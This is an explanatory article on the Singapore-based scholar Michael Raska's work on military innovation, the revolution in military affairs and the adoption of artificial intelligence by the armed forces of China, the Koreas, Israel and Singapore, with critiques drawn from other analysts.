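# Michael Raska on military innovation and artificial intelligence in Asia's armed forces

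## Who is Michael Raska, and what does he mean by military innovation?

Michael Raska studies military innovation, meaning how armed forces change the way they organise and fight. He built his career at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank within Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Most of his work concerns East Asia, including China's arms industry, the two Koreas, Singapore's forces, cyber conflict and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). His only book as sole author compares how Israel, Singapore and South Korea took up American and Soviet ideas about high-technology war. Since then he has argued that AI has begun a sixth wave of the "revolution in military affairs", a term explained below.

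### Career

Raska earned a BA in international studies from Missouri Southern State University in 2000, an MA in international relations from Yonsei University in Seoul in 2002 and a doctorate in public policy from the National University of Singapore in 2012, according to his Routledge author page. Between his master's and doctorate, he held a fellowship at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and worked as an analyst for the Samsung Economic Research Institute, according to his RSIS staff profile. He therefore had some first-hand experience of all three countries in his book.

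By the end of 2012 he was a research fellow at RSIS. He later became assistant professor and coordinator of its Military Transformations Programme, which RSIS set up in 2003 to study how armed forces develop and adopt disruptive technologies. He has taught at Singapore's command and staff college and done research and teaching for the Ministry of Defence and every branch of the Singapore Armed Forces. This work gives him unusual access, but it also means that when he writes about Singapore, he is assessing institutions he has worked for.

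In 2024 Raska joined the expert advisory group of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government had launched in 2023. In 2025 he became a non-resident senior research fellow at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank. The centre quoted him as saying he wanted to connect his findings on East Asia to Europe's security.

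His current post is less clear. RSIS still listed him as an assistant professor in January 2026. In July 2026, the staff list on RSIS's *Military Transformations Programme* page named another coordinator, Manoj Harjani, and omitted Raska, though the same page listed his publications. In October 2026, the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich published Raska's *Caught Between* (2026), an article on one of the centre's web talks.

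### Innovation, modernisation and revolution

For Raska, a military innovation is a change in how armed forces organise and fight, which new equipment alone does not bring about. For example, an army that gives drones to infantry companies but has them patrol and attack as before has modernised. If it then breaks up part of its artillery, lets drone crews choose targets and creates a career path for officers in the new branch, it has innovated. Raska was still pressing this distinction in 2026, when he complained that Western militaries often equate modernisation with innovation and warned that adding AI to old models of warfare may only help them do the same things faster.

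Scholars differ on how large a change must be to count as a military innovation, and Raska reviews their definitions in the opening chapter of his *Military Innovation in Small States* (2015). For the American political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen, an innovation forces one of a service's main combat arms to change its concepts of operation and its relation to the other arms, and to drop or downgrade traditional missions. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff distinguish major innovations, which change an organisation's goals, strategies or structure, from minor ones, which change only its tactics and technologies. The same episode can therefore count as an innovation on one definition and as routine improvement on another.

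Defence innovation is the wider process by which states, laboratories and firms turn ideas, money and technology into new defence capabilities. A country can excel at it and still get disappointing results in war. In *Transformations in the Israeli Defense Development and Production System*, an article for the Israeli military's journal, Nissim Hania makes this complaint about Israel, contrasting its celebrated arms industry with its forces' partial achievements on the battlefield.

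The revolution in military affairs (RMA) is the idea that new technology, combined with new doctrine and organisation, can abruptly change the character of war. Soviet strategists developed an early version in the 1980s under the name "military-technical revolution". The United States then took the lead with precision-guided weapons, surveillance systems and networks to connect them. The practical aim was to link "sensor to shooter", so that whoever spotted a target could pass its position almost at once to whoever was best placed to hit it, ideally from beyond the enemy's reach.

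Raska separates the RMA literature into three claims. The first is that information technology, together with new concepts and organisation, will dramatically raise military effectiveness. The second is that this gain will help against a widening range of threats, from guerrillas to tank armies. The third is that states which adopt the package will have a considerable advantage over those which do not. The first claim can be true for a state even if the second is false, as was roughly the case for Israel.

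### *Military Innovation in Small States*

When Raska's book appeared, scholars had been arguing for three decades about why armed forces change at all. Military organisations prize predictability because a failed experiment can lose a war, but failing to change can lose one too. Barry Posen's 1984 study of British, French and German doctrine between the world wars started much of the debate. He argued that civilians have to force change on reluctant generals, and do so when they are frightened enough by a foreign threat. Civilians usually lack the expertise, so they rely on maverick officers for it.

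Rosen disagreed, arguing that outside interference often fails and that change comes from senior officers who protect and promote younger ones with a new vision of war, a process that can take a decade. Other writers point to rivalry between army, navy and air force over money and missions. A fourth group emphasizes culture. Dima Adamsky, the best known of them on the RMA, argues that countries with different habits of strategic thought will develop different doctrines from the same technology.

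Raska objects that this literature deals largely with major change in great powers. A small state rarely invents a new way of war from nothing. It watches larger powers, decides which of their ideas suit its circumstances, and pays for what it can afford. So he asks how the worldwide spread of RMA ideas shaped the forces of selected small states, and how those states' experience influenced the theory.

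He compares Israel, Singapore and South Korea on three sets of variables. The first is adaptability, or how well a state adjusts its strategy, military organisation and operations when its security environment changes. The second is the ability to find, exploit and sustain "niche" innovations, which are selected improvements in concepts, organisation or technology that help a force prepare for and win wars. The third is strategic culture, the beliefs about war and the use of force that soldiers and officials have inherited from their country's history.

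If the aim is to explain why some small states innovate more than others, the second of these, a talent for niche innovation, comes close to restating what needs explaining. It can help explain the difference if an analyst can measure the talent in advance, for instance by looking at research budgets or at how a ministry picks its projects. Without such a measure, the analyst will tend to infer the talent from the innovations themselves.

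Raska also distinguishes between emulation, adaptation and innovation, and the distinction is easiest to see in South Korea. Emulation means learning from another country's forces and importing their methods. A 2016 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), to which Raska contributed the chapter on South Korean innovation, describes one example, in which Seoul applied lessons from the US military. CNAS attributes this to the growing North Korean threat, the technological gap between South Korea and the United States, and Seoul's wish for a self-reliant defence.

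In adaptation, a force adjusts its existing means and methods to its own needs, and South Korea did this alongside the copying. According to a summary of Raska's chronology by Abhishek Sharma of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, South Korea explored and first adopted RMA ideas in the 1990s, then moved to emulation and adaptation in the 2000s. Sharma attributes the process to external pressure from changes in American defence policy and the Korean threat, and to a domestic desire for self-reliance.

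Innovation in the full sense requires new concepts and structures. The line between adaptation and innovation is blurry, though, because Raska thinks many small adaptations can add up and speed innovation.

Raska finds that RMA-oriented innovation was "predominantly evolutionary" in all three countries, none of which transformed its forces in one leap. He attributes the differences in how they proceeded to the combination of his three sets of variables. An abstract for an RSIS seminar on Israel and South Korea alone, apparently an earlier version of the same argument, mainly emphasizes adaptability. It attributes differences in the pace, direction and scope of change to the two countries' differing strategic and operational flexibility.

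### Reverse asymmetry, worked through Israel

The book's subtitle is *Creating a Reverse Asymmetry*, a phrase Raska has explained most fully in relation to Israel. In his *Creating Reverse Asymmetry* (2012), a short RSIS commentary, the phrase means using better technology and better people to offset smaller numbers. The idea is much older than the RMA. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, spoke of "the few against the many".

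Besides numbers, reverse asymmetry covers the effort to regain an advantage over opponents who have learned to avoid a small state's conventional strengths. An opponent who keeps losing tank battles, for example, will stop fighting them and turn to rockets, tunnels or fighters hidden among civilians, which puts the stronger army at a new kind of disadvantage. *Creating Reverse Asymmetry*, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) version of Raska's argument, also ties the principle to keeping an edge against an evolving threat.

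The Yom Kippur War of 1973 exposed serious deficiencies in the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). The IDF looked for technical and tactical remedies and tried them in Lebanon in 1982. Raska credits Israel with the first combat use of "smart" technologies in that war, and lists remotely piloted aircraft, integrated electronic warfare, real-time command and intelligence systems, and precision munitions. (American aircraft had dropped laser-guided bombs in Vietnam, so the claim holds for the combination but not for every item.) Soviet, American and European strategists studied the results closely. The IDF saw nothing revolutionary in the results and fitted the new tools into its existing way of war.

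Other writers confirm that part of the account. In *The Israeli Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter of his book on the subject, Adamsky writes that the 1982 techniques remained a tactical speciality of the air force, and that the war even led the IDF to favour quantity over new concepts. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment commissioned a study by the American historian Eliot Cohen and his colleagues, who met what Cohen called a "uniformly negative reaction" in Israel to the idea of an RMA. Israel's most famous innovation was therefore minor on Farrell and Terriff's scale.

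According to Raska, the threat also changed in the early 1990s, as the danger of conventional invasion receded and the danger from missiles, unconventional weapons and low-intensity conflict grew. In *While You're Busy Making Other Plans*, the Israeli general Itai Brun describes the same process from the adversaries' side. He argues that Syria, Iraq, Iran, Hizballah, Hamas and al-Qaeda formed a kind of learning community, and that the similarities between their tactics are no coincidence. He calls the result the "Other RMA".

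*Continuity and Change in Israel's Security Conceptions* (Raska and Stonaker, 2011), a summary of a talk by Raska, describes two camps in the IDF, divided over how to respond. Traditionalists argued that Israel had used these technologies long before anyone called them an RMA, and that better weapons would not change its basic predicament, since it cannot use military means to force its enemies to end the conflict. Reformers thought the old concepts were obsolete, and that the point of the RMA was to develop ideas and organisations that could use the technology well against irregular opponents.

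The IDF tried the reformers' ideas, and it went badly. From the late 1990s it increasingly based its plans on new concepts such as Systemic Operational Design, an elaborate method for thinking through a campaign, which shaped its 2006 doctrine. Officers argued over the method's complicated language and whether anyone could apply it in practice. The argument peaked after that summer's war against Hizballah in Lebanon, and the IDF began to rethink its doctrine.

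The IDF's next concept was called "firepower and combined arms". It lets a ground commander who identifies a target take direct control of any available weapon, whether an aircraft, a missile on a ship or an artillery battery. The concept treats state and non-state enemies alike and blurs the old division of labour between the services. This looks much more like innovation in the strict sense than anything in 1982, because it changes who may order whom to fire. It is also the clearest instance of reverse asymmetry, because when the enemy shows himself only briefly, an army that can strike in that time recovers some of its advantage.

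Raska did not present it as a solution. The IDF still had to prepare simultaneously for guerrilla and terrorist attacks, conventional war and ballistic missiles, and he noted that people inside and outside Israel were increasingly questioning its performance.

The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 strengthened those doubts. Four days later, Raska published *The Myth of a Technology Shield*, a commentary for RSIS. *Israel's innovation as a main pillar of defence planning* (2024), a chapter from the BESA Center for Strategic Studies in Israel, applies Raska's model to Israel and finds that the attack exposed the limits of a small state with a tight budget and constant immediate threats. Reverse asymmetry is an aim, and Israel's record gives little reason to think that a state that achieves it will keep it.

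### How much can three countries show?

Robert Farley, an American political scientist, criticized Adamsky's comparison of the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel on grounds that also apply to Raska's. Farley (2010) wrote in *Sunday Book Review* that the cases "aren't independent observations", since all of them were part of how RMA doctrine developed. Israel's 1982 war influenced American thinking, which then influenced South Korea. Raska could fairly reply that he is studying how ideas travel in both directions, but this means his three countries are not three separate confirmations of a general rule.

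All three countries are rich or became so, have conscription and a capable arms industry, and keep close military ties with the United States. A small state that wanted an RMA and failed to get one would have been a useful fourth case. The comparison can trace how change happened in each country, and even one well-documented counterexample is enough to refute the strong claim that a state must take up the RMA abruptly or not at all. But with three sets of variables and only three countries, it cannot isolate which variable caused the change.

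The Israeli case also has a rival explanation. In *The Art of Military Innovation*, Luttwak and Shamir (2023) attribute the IDF's inventiveness to two features of its structure. The army, air force and navy belong to a single service, and short tenures constantly renew the officer corps. Raska's "organisational adaptability" is broad enough to cover both features, but that breadth is as much a weakness as a strength. Luttwak and Shamir name a specific arrangement, so their explanation could be tested if another country copied it.

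The main finding is similarly loose. If small adaptations can add up to innovation, an observer needs to know when enough of them have accumulated. Otherwise, almost any history will look evolutionary when examined closely. The IDF took decades of piecemeal work to reach the firepower concept, which still broke sharply with its earlier rules. That change looks gradual if dated from the first experiments, but abrupt if dated from the moment the doctrine changed.

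## Does AI amount to a new revolution in military affairs?

Raska thinks a new phase of the RMA has begun, but he doesn't claim that it will overturn warfare. He makes the case in *The Sixth RMA Wave* (2020), a *Journal of Strategic Studies* article that later became the first chapter of *Defence Innovation and the 4th Industrial Revolution* (2022), which he edited with Katarzyna Zysk and Ian Bowers. He argues that five waves of RMA thinking since the 1980s all delivered less than they promised, and that a sixth, driven by AI and autonomous systems, began in the mid-2010s. He expects it to affect some countries far more than others, but to spread widely enough to change armed forces on every side of the main geopolitical divides.

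### Five waves of one revolution

Raska takes his list of earlier waves from the strategist Colin Gray, who had sketched it briefly in 2006:

1. In the early 1980s, Soviet strategists worked out the theory of a military-technical revolution. Its centrepiece was the "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network joining sensors to long-range precision weapons.
2. In the early 1990s, the American military studied the Soviet theory and adapted it.
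3. In the mid-to-late 1990s, the debate peaked in the United States, along with enthusiasm for information technology.
4. In the early 2000s, the Pentagon under Donald Rumsfeld put some of these ideas into practice and called the effort "defence transformation".
5. From 2005 onwards, with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan going badly, critics turned on the whole idea.

The starting date is debatable. In *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, Watts (2011) writes that Soviet theorists were discussing such a revolution from the mid-1970s. He also describes how the idea reached the United States, where in 1992 the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment began circulating a study by Andrew Krepinevich, then an army lieutenant colonel. Krepinevich examined whether the Soviets were right that precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command would fundamentally change war.

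A "wave" in this scheme is a phase of debate as much as a change in how armed forces fight, since the last of the five consisted largely of doubt. Raska also treats all five as parts of a single revolution built on information technology, which he calls the IT-RMA. AI would therefore bring the second revolution, not the sixth, and the past experience that counts against it is one long disappointment rather than five separate failures. Richard Bitzinger, his RSIS colleague and frequent co-author, blurs this distinction by presenting the five waves as five RMAs in *The 4th Industrial Revolution, Military-Civil Fusion, and the Next RMA*, a 2022 essay for the journal *Insight Turkey*.

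Raska explains every shortfall in much the same way. The theorists' ambitions exceeded what the technology, budgets and operational abilities of their day allowed. Armed forces mostly added digital technology to their existing ships, aircraft and vehicles, and improved steadily for decades as a result. He says some ideas did mature, such as network-centric warfare, in which units share information over common networks.

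Raska is more critical of the transformation years in *The AI Wave in Military Affairs* (2022), a chapter that grew out of a December 2021 symposium at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. Drawing on Lawrence Freedman, he writes that officials justified almost any proposal as a new way of thinking and fighting, which he sees as a sign of disorientation. He also repeats the sceptics' complaint that planners tried to solve complex strategic problems with technology and forgot that enemies adapt, as Israel's enemies had done.

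### What Raska thinks has changed

Raska gives three reasons why the AI wave differs from earlier ones, the first of which is rivalry. For the first time in decades, the United States faces a peer competitor, China, that can carry out its own AI-driven RMA. In the Tokyo chapter, Raska adds Russia "to a lesser degree" and says this contest differs from the Cold War because the rivals' economies now depend on each other. He argues that the pressure to find new technology grows as the American lead shrinks.

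The second reason is where the technology comes from. Raska draws on the idea of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution". According to Bitzinger, the first industrial revolution ran on steam and iron, the second ran on steel, oil and electricity, and the third began with the transistor in the 1950s. The fourth combines AI with robotics, 3D printing, quantum computing and other new fields. Commercial firms now do most of this work, and armed forces adapt the results, a process Raska calls "spinning on". Bitzinger estimates that commercial research spending worldwide is around ten times military research spending.

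Armed forces have borrowed from industry before, and Bitzinger gives the example of microelectronics in the 1960s. Raska concedes the point, so he is claiming a difference in scale. That difference matters most for smaller countries. A state that could never afford to design a fighter jet may still have software companies, and Raska expects Israel, Singapore and South Korea to develop niche technologies that bring them military, economic and political influence.

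His third reason is the changing role of people in combat. Algorithms may shape what commanders decide, and militaries envisage using lethal autonomous weapons. The Tokyo chapter gives two examples from air forces. A "combat cloud" combines data from many sources into one live picture, identifies targets and assigns each to the most suitable "shooter", whether in the air, on the surface or underwater. A "virtual backseater" algorithm runs an aircraft's sensors and navigation so that the crew has less to do. The US Air Force flew one on a U-2 spy plane in December 2020.

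The combat cloud is recognisably the old "sensor to shooter" link, with software doing more of the matching between them. A weapon that chooses its own targets would be a larger change, because it takes a decision away from a person instead of helping that person act faster.

### Can rivals cancel each other's advantage?

After arguing that AI is different, Raska writes that the main issue is whether a Chinese AI-RMA can nullify, or at least weaken, the American one. He treats this as more important than the question in his title, whether this wave will bring a fundamental break in warfare.

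Suppose AI lets American forces find and hit targets in half the time. If Chinese forces manage the same, a war between them would look very different from past wars, but neither side would have gained an advantage. A much more modest tool could give one side an advantage if the other lacked it. A revolution in how wars are fought is therefore different from a shift in power, and the older RMA literature tended to conflate the two when it promised adopters a considerable advantage over everyone else.

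This question is more useful to a defence ministry than whether AI is a revolution, but the second question still matters because nobody can say how much of an advantage a rival has cancelled without knowing how large it was. Raska offers no way to measure that advantage. He also frames the contest as one AI programme against another. His work on Israel suggests that rivals have other options, since opponents there blunted a high-technology army without building one themselves.

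It is also no longer clear which side needs to cancel the other's lead. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked at Google and at Airbus's defence arm, argued in August 2026 in RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* that if machines do most of the fighting, victory will go to whichever power can combine AI with robotics and build the resulting machines by the million. He writes that China is that power today. His commentary rests on a large assumption, and a war decided by submarines or satellites might reward other strengths. But Raska described the problem in 2020 as a threat to an American advantage, and on Urbanski's view the Americans would be the ones trying to catch up.

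### What the edited volumes add

Raska's article makes a broad argument with little detail on any one country. The two volumes he edited supply much of that detail, although other contributors wrote most of it, and not all of them agree with him.

The 2022 volume first appeared as a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. Raska, Zysk and Bowers designed it to compare large, rich states with small ones that have to choose what they can afford. Zoe Stanley-Lockman finds that the American armed services each innovate in their own way, with uneven success. Elsa Kania describes a much more centralised effort in China. Zysk argues that Russia's plans exceed its resources and will continue to, though it has shown some skill at experimenting, including with AI in "grey zone" operations that stop short of open war.

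Yoram Evron, writing before October 2023, judges Israel's approach highly successful and credits the close ties between its technology firms and its military. Magnus Petersson finds that Sweden, Denmark and Norway are spending significant sums on these technologies but saying little in public about how their forces would use them. Their debate is mostly about law and ethics. In Raska's terms, the Scandinavians were pursuing defence innovation but showed little sign of military innovation.

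In the last chapter, *Not so disruptive after all*, Bowers and Kirchberger (2022) use the South China Sea and the Baltic to examine whether the new technologies will upset the struggle for sea control, meaning the ability to use a stretch of sea and keep an enemy from using it. They expect a fiercer contest between detection and stealth, and between range and lethality, but no essential change in naval warfare. This conclusion is awkward for Raska because Bowers co-edited the volume with him, and naval warfare would be central to any war between China and the United States.

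The second volume is Raska and Bitzinger's *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023). In the introduction, they ask how modern armed forces are integrating AI, what its strategic impact is, and what influences whether they adopt it. Raska also asked the last question in his book on small states, but the countries in this volume are mostly larger.

Three of the ten chapters deal with general themes. Jean-Marc Rickli and Federico Mantellassi cover military uses of AI and their consequences for international security, Tate Nurkin covers technological governance, and Cansu Canca covers how to put an ethics framework into practice. The rest go by country or region:

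| Country or region | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Simona Soare | Why regional approaches lag behind |
| United States | Zoe Stanley-Lockman | Whether ethical governance brings a competitive advantage |
| China | Qi Haotian | The evolution of AI development |
| Russia | Vadim Kozyulin | The national AI strategy |
| Russia | Samuel Bendett | Military AI developments |
| Japan and South Korea | Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi | A comparison of strategic perspectives |
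| Australia | Kate Devitt and Damian Copeland | Governance of AI in defence |

Half the chapters have governance, ethics or morality in their titles. The 2022 volume was mainly about whether AI would disrupt warfare and who was adopting it. By 2023 the editors gave as much space to how states should control it. Neither Israel nor Singapore has a chapter, which is a pity because Raska's theory owes much to them. Together, the volumes support his claim that AI spreads unevenly much better than they support any claim that it is revolutionary.

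### What success would take

In *Strategic Competition for Emerging Military Technologies* (*PRISM*, 2020), Raska sets out a way to judge how far a force has progressed in military innovation. Following Thomas Mahnken, he divides innovation into three overlapping phases. In the speculation phase, people notice that a technology might solve an operational problem. In the experimentation phase, the services set up battle laboratories and trial units. In the implementation phase, they create new formations, rewrite doctrine, shift funding, open new career paths and train in the field with the new methods.

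This partly fixes a weakness of the small-states book, which left unclear when many small adaptations add up to an innovation. An observer can check, for example, whether an army has a drone branch in which an officer can make a career. Raska still does not say how many of these signs are enough, and a ministry can produce several of them, such as a formal strategy or a new unit, without changing how its forces fight.

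He also ranks countries by what their arms industries can do. "Critical innovators" work at the technological frontier, "adapters and modifiers" improve on advanced designs, and "copiers" reproduce existing designs.

The Tokyo chapter adds that, to succeed, a force needs sustained funding, organisational expertise (including strong military and commercial research bases) and the institutional agility to put new ideas into practice, all while keeping its existing capabilities intact. These requirements would have applied equally to tanks in 1930, but the obstacles Raska names are more specific to AI.

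One obstacle is trust. Commanders have to decide how far to rely on AI in systems where a failure can kill, and Raska cites a warning from the engineer Missy Cummings that earlier promises of this kind ended in costly failures. An enemy may also feed a system false data. The other obstacle is integration across the services. An army, a navy, an air force and a cyber command each have their own networks and battle-management software, and a combat cloud only works if data can pass between them in real time. Raska notes that AI can ease some of that work but then creates new problems of trust. This links the two obstacles, because commanders have to take more on faith as software runs more of the chain.

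Both issues were still under discussion in 2026. Steckler (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that trust in AI systems will determine how widely the American military uses them. He wants the Pentagon to invest in testing and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and to set minimum requirements for integrating systems.

The funding condition looks less certain. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, agrees that institutions, not technology, hold the United States back in military AI. But he argues that shortage pushes America's adversaries towards choices that make their weapons deadlier than well-funded Western procurement allows. His evidence includes strike data on the Lancet, a Russian drone that loiters over an area and then dives onto a target. Raska calls for both steady funding and agility, but if Ruzic is right, plentiful funding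 can hinder agility.

### Why should this wave do better?

Gray, who supplied Raska's list, was a critic of the RMA. According to an article on drone warfare in Military Strategy Magazine, he objected that it drew attention to the high-intensity conventional wars the Pentagon liked to think about, at a time when many observers expected low-intensity conflict. The historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray argued more broadly that such revolutions have little influence above the tactical and operational levels and are no "substitute for strategy", as summarised in The Strategy Bridge's *Why RMAs Still Matter*. An earlier article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that the United States has misunderstood RMA theory, and that it should settle its objectives first and let those dictate which technologies to develop, instead of guessing at the next generation of its existing platforms.

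Raska can accept most of this. He says that success will not come from technological innovation alone and depends on matching ends, ways and means. He also takes account of an opponent's response when he asks about rivals cancelling each other's advantage. Critics of transformation said its planners had left that response out.

The poor record of the earlier waves is harder for Raska to answer, and the three differences he sees in the AI wave do not help him equally. Rivalry provides a motive and probably money, but the Soviet theorists of the first wave also had a peer competitor, and their country never built the force they described. Civilian technology is his best reply, because he blames the earlier failures partly on immature technology and tight budgets, and a huge commercial industry eases both problems. The changed role of people in combat does not help, because it describes what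 the AI wave would look like if it succeeded and gives no reason to expect that it will.

Anthony King, a British scholar of war, argues in *Robot Wars* (2024) that scholars overestimate what swarms of autonomous drones can do, underestimate how much they depend on other weapons, and wrongly assume that they favour the attacker. In his book *AI, Automation, and War*, he examines how armed forces have used AI over the past decade and finds that they use it to process data faster and on a larger scale than people can, rather than to replace commanders. His work is consistent with Raska's more modest claim that algorithms may shape human decisions, but it counts against the picture of future combat dominated by autonomous weapons. Raska presents that picture more as what militaries envisage than as his own prediction.

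Bitzinger's doubts are about timing. In *4IR*, Bitzinger (2021) wrote that past RMAs had overpromised but that this one might deliver. In his *Insight Turkey* essay, he quotes Raska as saying that the AI-RMA "signifies a real disruptive shift in warfare", but warns that the effects will probably take decades to be felt and that nobody should expect new weapons to upset military balances quickly. A change that takes decades may be profound, but an RMA is supposed to be abrupt. Raska found gradual change in all three of the small states he studied, so he could accept a gradual AI wave, though he would then have to give up some of the language of disruption.

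Raska's most recent warning, in an October 2026 article for ETH Zurich, suggests that the AI wave could fail if militaries "bolt AI" onto outdated conceptions of warfare. Rethinking those conceptions is the first of his five priorities. He describes Western militaries as committed to large platforms, hierarchical command and physical destruction, even though cheap, adaptable weapons are challenging expensive ones and states increasingly achieve strategic effects through information, economic pressure and control of supply chains. Drones and software can change within months, while doctrine and procurement take years.

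This is very close to his diagnosis of the IT-RMA, in which armed forces fitted digital technology to existing platforms and made incremental gains. So by his own account the AI wave could disappoint for the same reason as the earlier ones, and armies will still have to change their doctrine themselves, even with Chinese competition and clever start-ups. Analysts disagree about how far the problem extends. *The Unfinished Military Revolution*, from the Brussels research centre CSDS, similarly faults Europe for rearming with legacy platforms, but credits both the United States and China with buying weapons to fit their own operational concepts. Raska criticises Western militaries generally, and Ruzic's findings on American procurement support him.

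The October article also gives civilian technology a different role in Raska's argument. In 2020 he treated commercial firms mainly as a source of inventions that armed forces could adapt. By 2026 he saw them shaping the infrastructure and even the operational concepts of AI-driven warfare, and bringing commercial priorities and new dependencies with them. He now thinks the central question is who directs defence innovation, and he wants governments to keep the authority to define military requirements and decide which risks are acceptable.

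## How does he read the adoption of AI in China, the Koreas and Southeast Asia?

Raska treats China as the one Asian power able to challenge the United States in military AI. He studies Singapore and South Korea as smaller states that can find a niche, but writes little about the rest of Southeast Asia in his main works on AI. In 2021 he won a grant of $61,812 for a book comparing how selected East Asian militaries develop and use the technology. According to RSIS's project page, *Artificial Intelligence in Asian Armies*, the comparison could help Singapore's defence policymakers notice new approaches to combat and question their own strategic assumptions.

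### China's third stage

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describes its modernisation as three overlapping stages. Mechanization means acquiring modern ships, tanks and aircraft. Informatization means connecting them through sensors and networks, with information technology as the main source of military strength. Intelligentization adds AI to sensing, command and weapons. Software might pick out a ship in satellite images, recommend which missile battery should attack it and steer a swarm of drones to jam its radar. In an informatized force, people would do most of that work, using data from the network.

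Raska and Bitzinger (2022), in *Chinese and Russian Military Modernization and the 4IR*, use "intelligentization" to cover military use of the whole Fourth Industrial Revolution, including robotics and quantum computing. They emphasise 2017, when Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization and the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. China's 2019 defence white paper was more cautious, describing intelligent warfare as "on the horizon".

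The two rely mostly on official plans, speeches and Western studies, which are good evidence of what Beijing wants but weaker on what the PLA can do. Later research supports their account of Beijing's intentions. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, finds that the 2020 edition of a strategy text from China's National Defense University made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict.

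### Military-civil fusion and its limits

Companies do most AI research, so the PLA needs access to their work. China's policy of military-civil fusion joins its civilian and military technology sectors so that each can draw on the other. Armed forces have long bought finished civilian products and adapted them. Under fusion, civilian and military engineers work together from the earliest research and contribute to what Bitzinger, writing alone in Insight Turkey, calls a common "technology well".

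Suppose a company makes image-recognition software for traffic cameras. Under the older approach, the military would buy the program and adapt it to find tanks. Under fusion, the company and a military laboratory would develop the recognition method together, and the company could sell a civilian version.

Raska and Bitzinger write that in 2017 Beijing created a commission under the party's Central Committee to speed the transfer of AI from companies and research institutes to the PLA. Beijing also encouraged firms outside the defence industry to sell directly to the military for the first time. The PLA's Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and electronic warfare until Beijing dissolved it in 2024, signed agreements with universities and stationed officers inside a software company.

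Raska and Bitzinger credit China with motivation, money and manpower. By China's official figures, its military spending grew at least 600% after inflation between 1999 and 2019. Russia also wants to combine military and civilian science, but its budget is much smaller and its economy less innovative, so it has concentrated on AI and autonomous systems. Raska and Bitzinger think the two countries might cooperate, though they doubt that Moscow would want to be the junior partner.

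They also saw weaknesses in China. When they wrote, much of its high-tech industry still depended on imported technology, designs and manufacturing equipment. Private firms lacked access to large test facilities and might be allowed to supply only less sensitive components. Fusion also did little for missiles and submarines, which China was developing intensively anyway. They were not certain that Xi's version would work better than earlier attempts, but expected him to persist because he had tied his personal authority to it.

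Their shorter commentary, *The Contours of Emerging Technologies and Future Warfare* (2022), is bolder. It forecasts that China's economy will probably overtake America's in the 2030s and that its armed forces will roughly match America's by the 2040s. They give no calculation for either date, and the doubts about fusion in their longer study are a reason to treat the military date as a guess.

### China in 2025 and 2026

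The dependence on imports soon became a serious problem. In late 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, with the stated aim of slowing its military AI. John Lee assesses the effect in *The Very Long Game* (2024), a collection of 25 country studies edited by Heiko Borchert, Torben Schütz and Joseph Verbovszky. He leaves open whether China's methods can still produce results under such pressure, but thinks its domestic means of developing AI are robust.

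Software has been easier for China to get than chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* reports that Chinese developers of military and security applications favoured Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. Chinese companies have since released strong open models of their own, so this dependence probably matters less now.

Lee also reports that most Chinese analysts, and many foreign ones, think the PLA is far from a revolutionary use of AI. The PLA already uses AI in logistics, training simulations, wargames and weapons development, but it still struggles to make its services fight together. Colonel Koichiro Takagi of Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force raised a related doubt in the title of his 2025 article, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*

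The PLA's problems with people may be worse than its problems with technology. *AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (Seow, 2026) summarises an RSIS workshop held in February 2026. Dennis Wilder of Georgetown University said there that PLA intelligence branches share little with each other and often report directly to Xi, which creates bottlenecks. He warned that if Xi values political loyalty over competence, groupthink will follow. James Char of RSIS noted that the Central Military Commission was reportedly understaffed after two senior generals were removed in January.

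AI can sort satellite images faster, but it can't stop officers from withholding bad news out of fear. Raska would presumably agree, since he has argued for years that technology needs the right organisation around it. Yet in their 2022 study, he and Bitzinger look for China's weaknesses mainly in industry and say little about how PLA officers make decisions.

At the workshop, Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong said that Beijing fears letting technology companies grow influential enough to challenge the party, and has cracked down on several. This creates a difficulty for fusion, which relies on the initiative of firms whose independence the party wants to limit.

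China is still learning from the war in Ukraine. Yang Zi of RSIS told the workshop that Chinese observers were unimpressed by Russia's command structures and struck that cheap drones could destroy expensive equipment. He expects the PLA to concentrate on AI-assisted command, electronic warfare and logistics. These useful improvements look more like the steady adaptation Raska found in small states than a sudden revolution.

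### The two Koreas

Raska's earlier work showed that South Korea borrowed American ideas about high-technology war and adapted them to its own needs. The country's AI programme continues this pattern. According to Youngwook Park's chapter in *The Very Long Game*, the defence ministry plans to move gradually from AI that recognises things, such as an object in a surveillance image, to AI that helps people decide. The plans include a National Defense AI Center, pilot units and a command network resembling the American project to connect all the services.

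In Raska's terms, the network is mostly emulation. The pilot units are more interesting because they let soldiers find out what the technology is good for before the whole force adopts it. These trials put South Korea in the experimentation phase of Raska's scheme. The country would reach implementation if they changed its doctrine and its ordinary units.

South Korea is usefully compared with Japan because they have similar neighbours, ageing populations and the same main ally. At the RSIS workshop, Brian Waidelich of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, said that South Korea appears to have moved faster. He attributed this to more centralised military decisions, repeated testing in demonstration units and concrete targets for personnel and capabilities. He thought wider social caution about military technology may also slow Japan, but he did not think the country's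 history settled the matter.

Waidelich expects AI to help both countries cope with a shortage of recruits by making their forces more efficient, without replacing soldiers outright. This gives South Korea a reason to adopt AI that has little to do with revolutionising warfare. With fewer young people to recruit, its army needs machines to watch the border, even if they do it no better than soldiers did.

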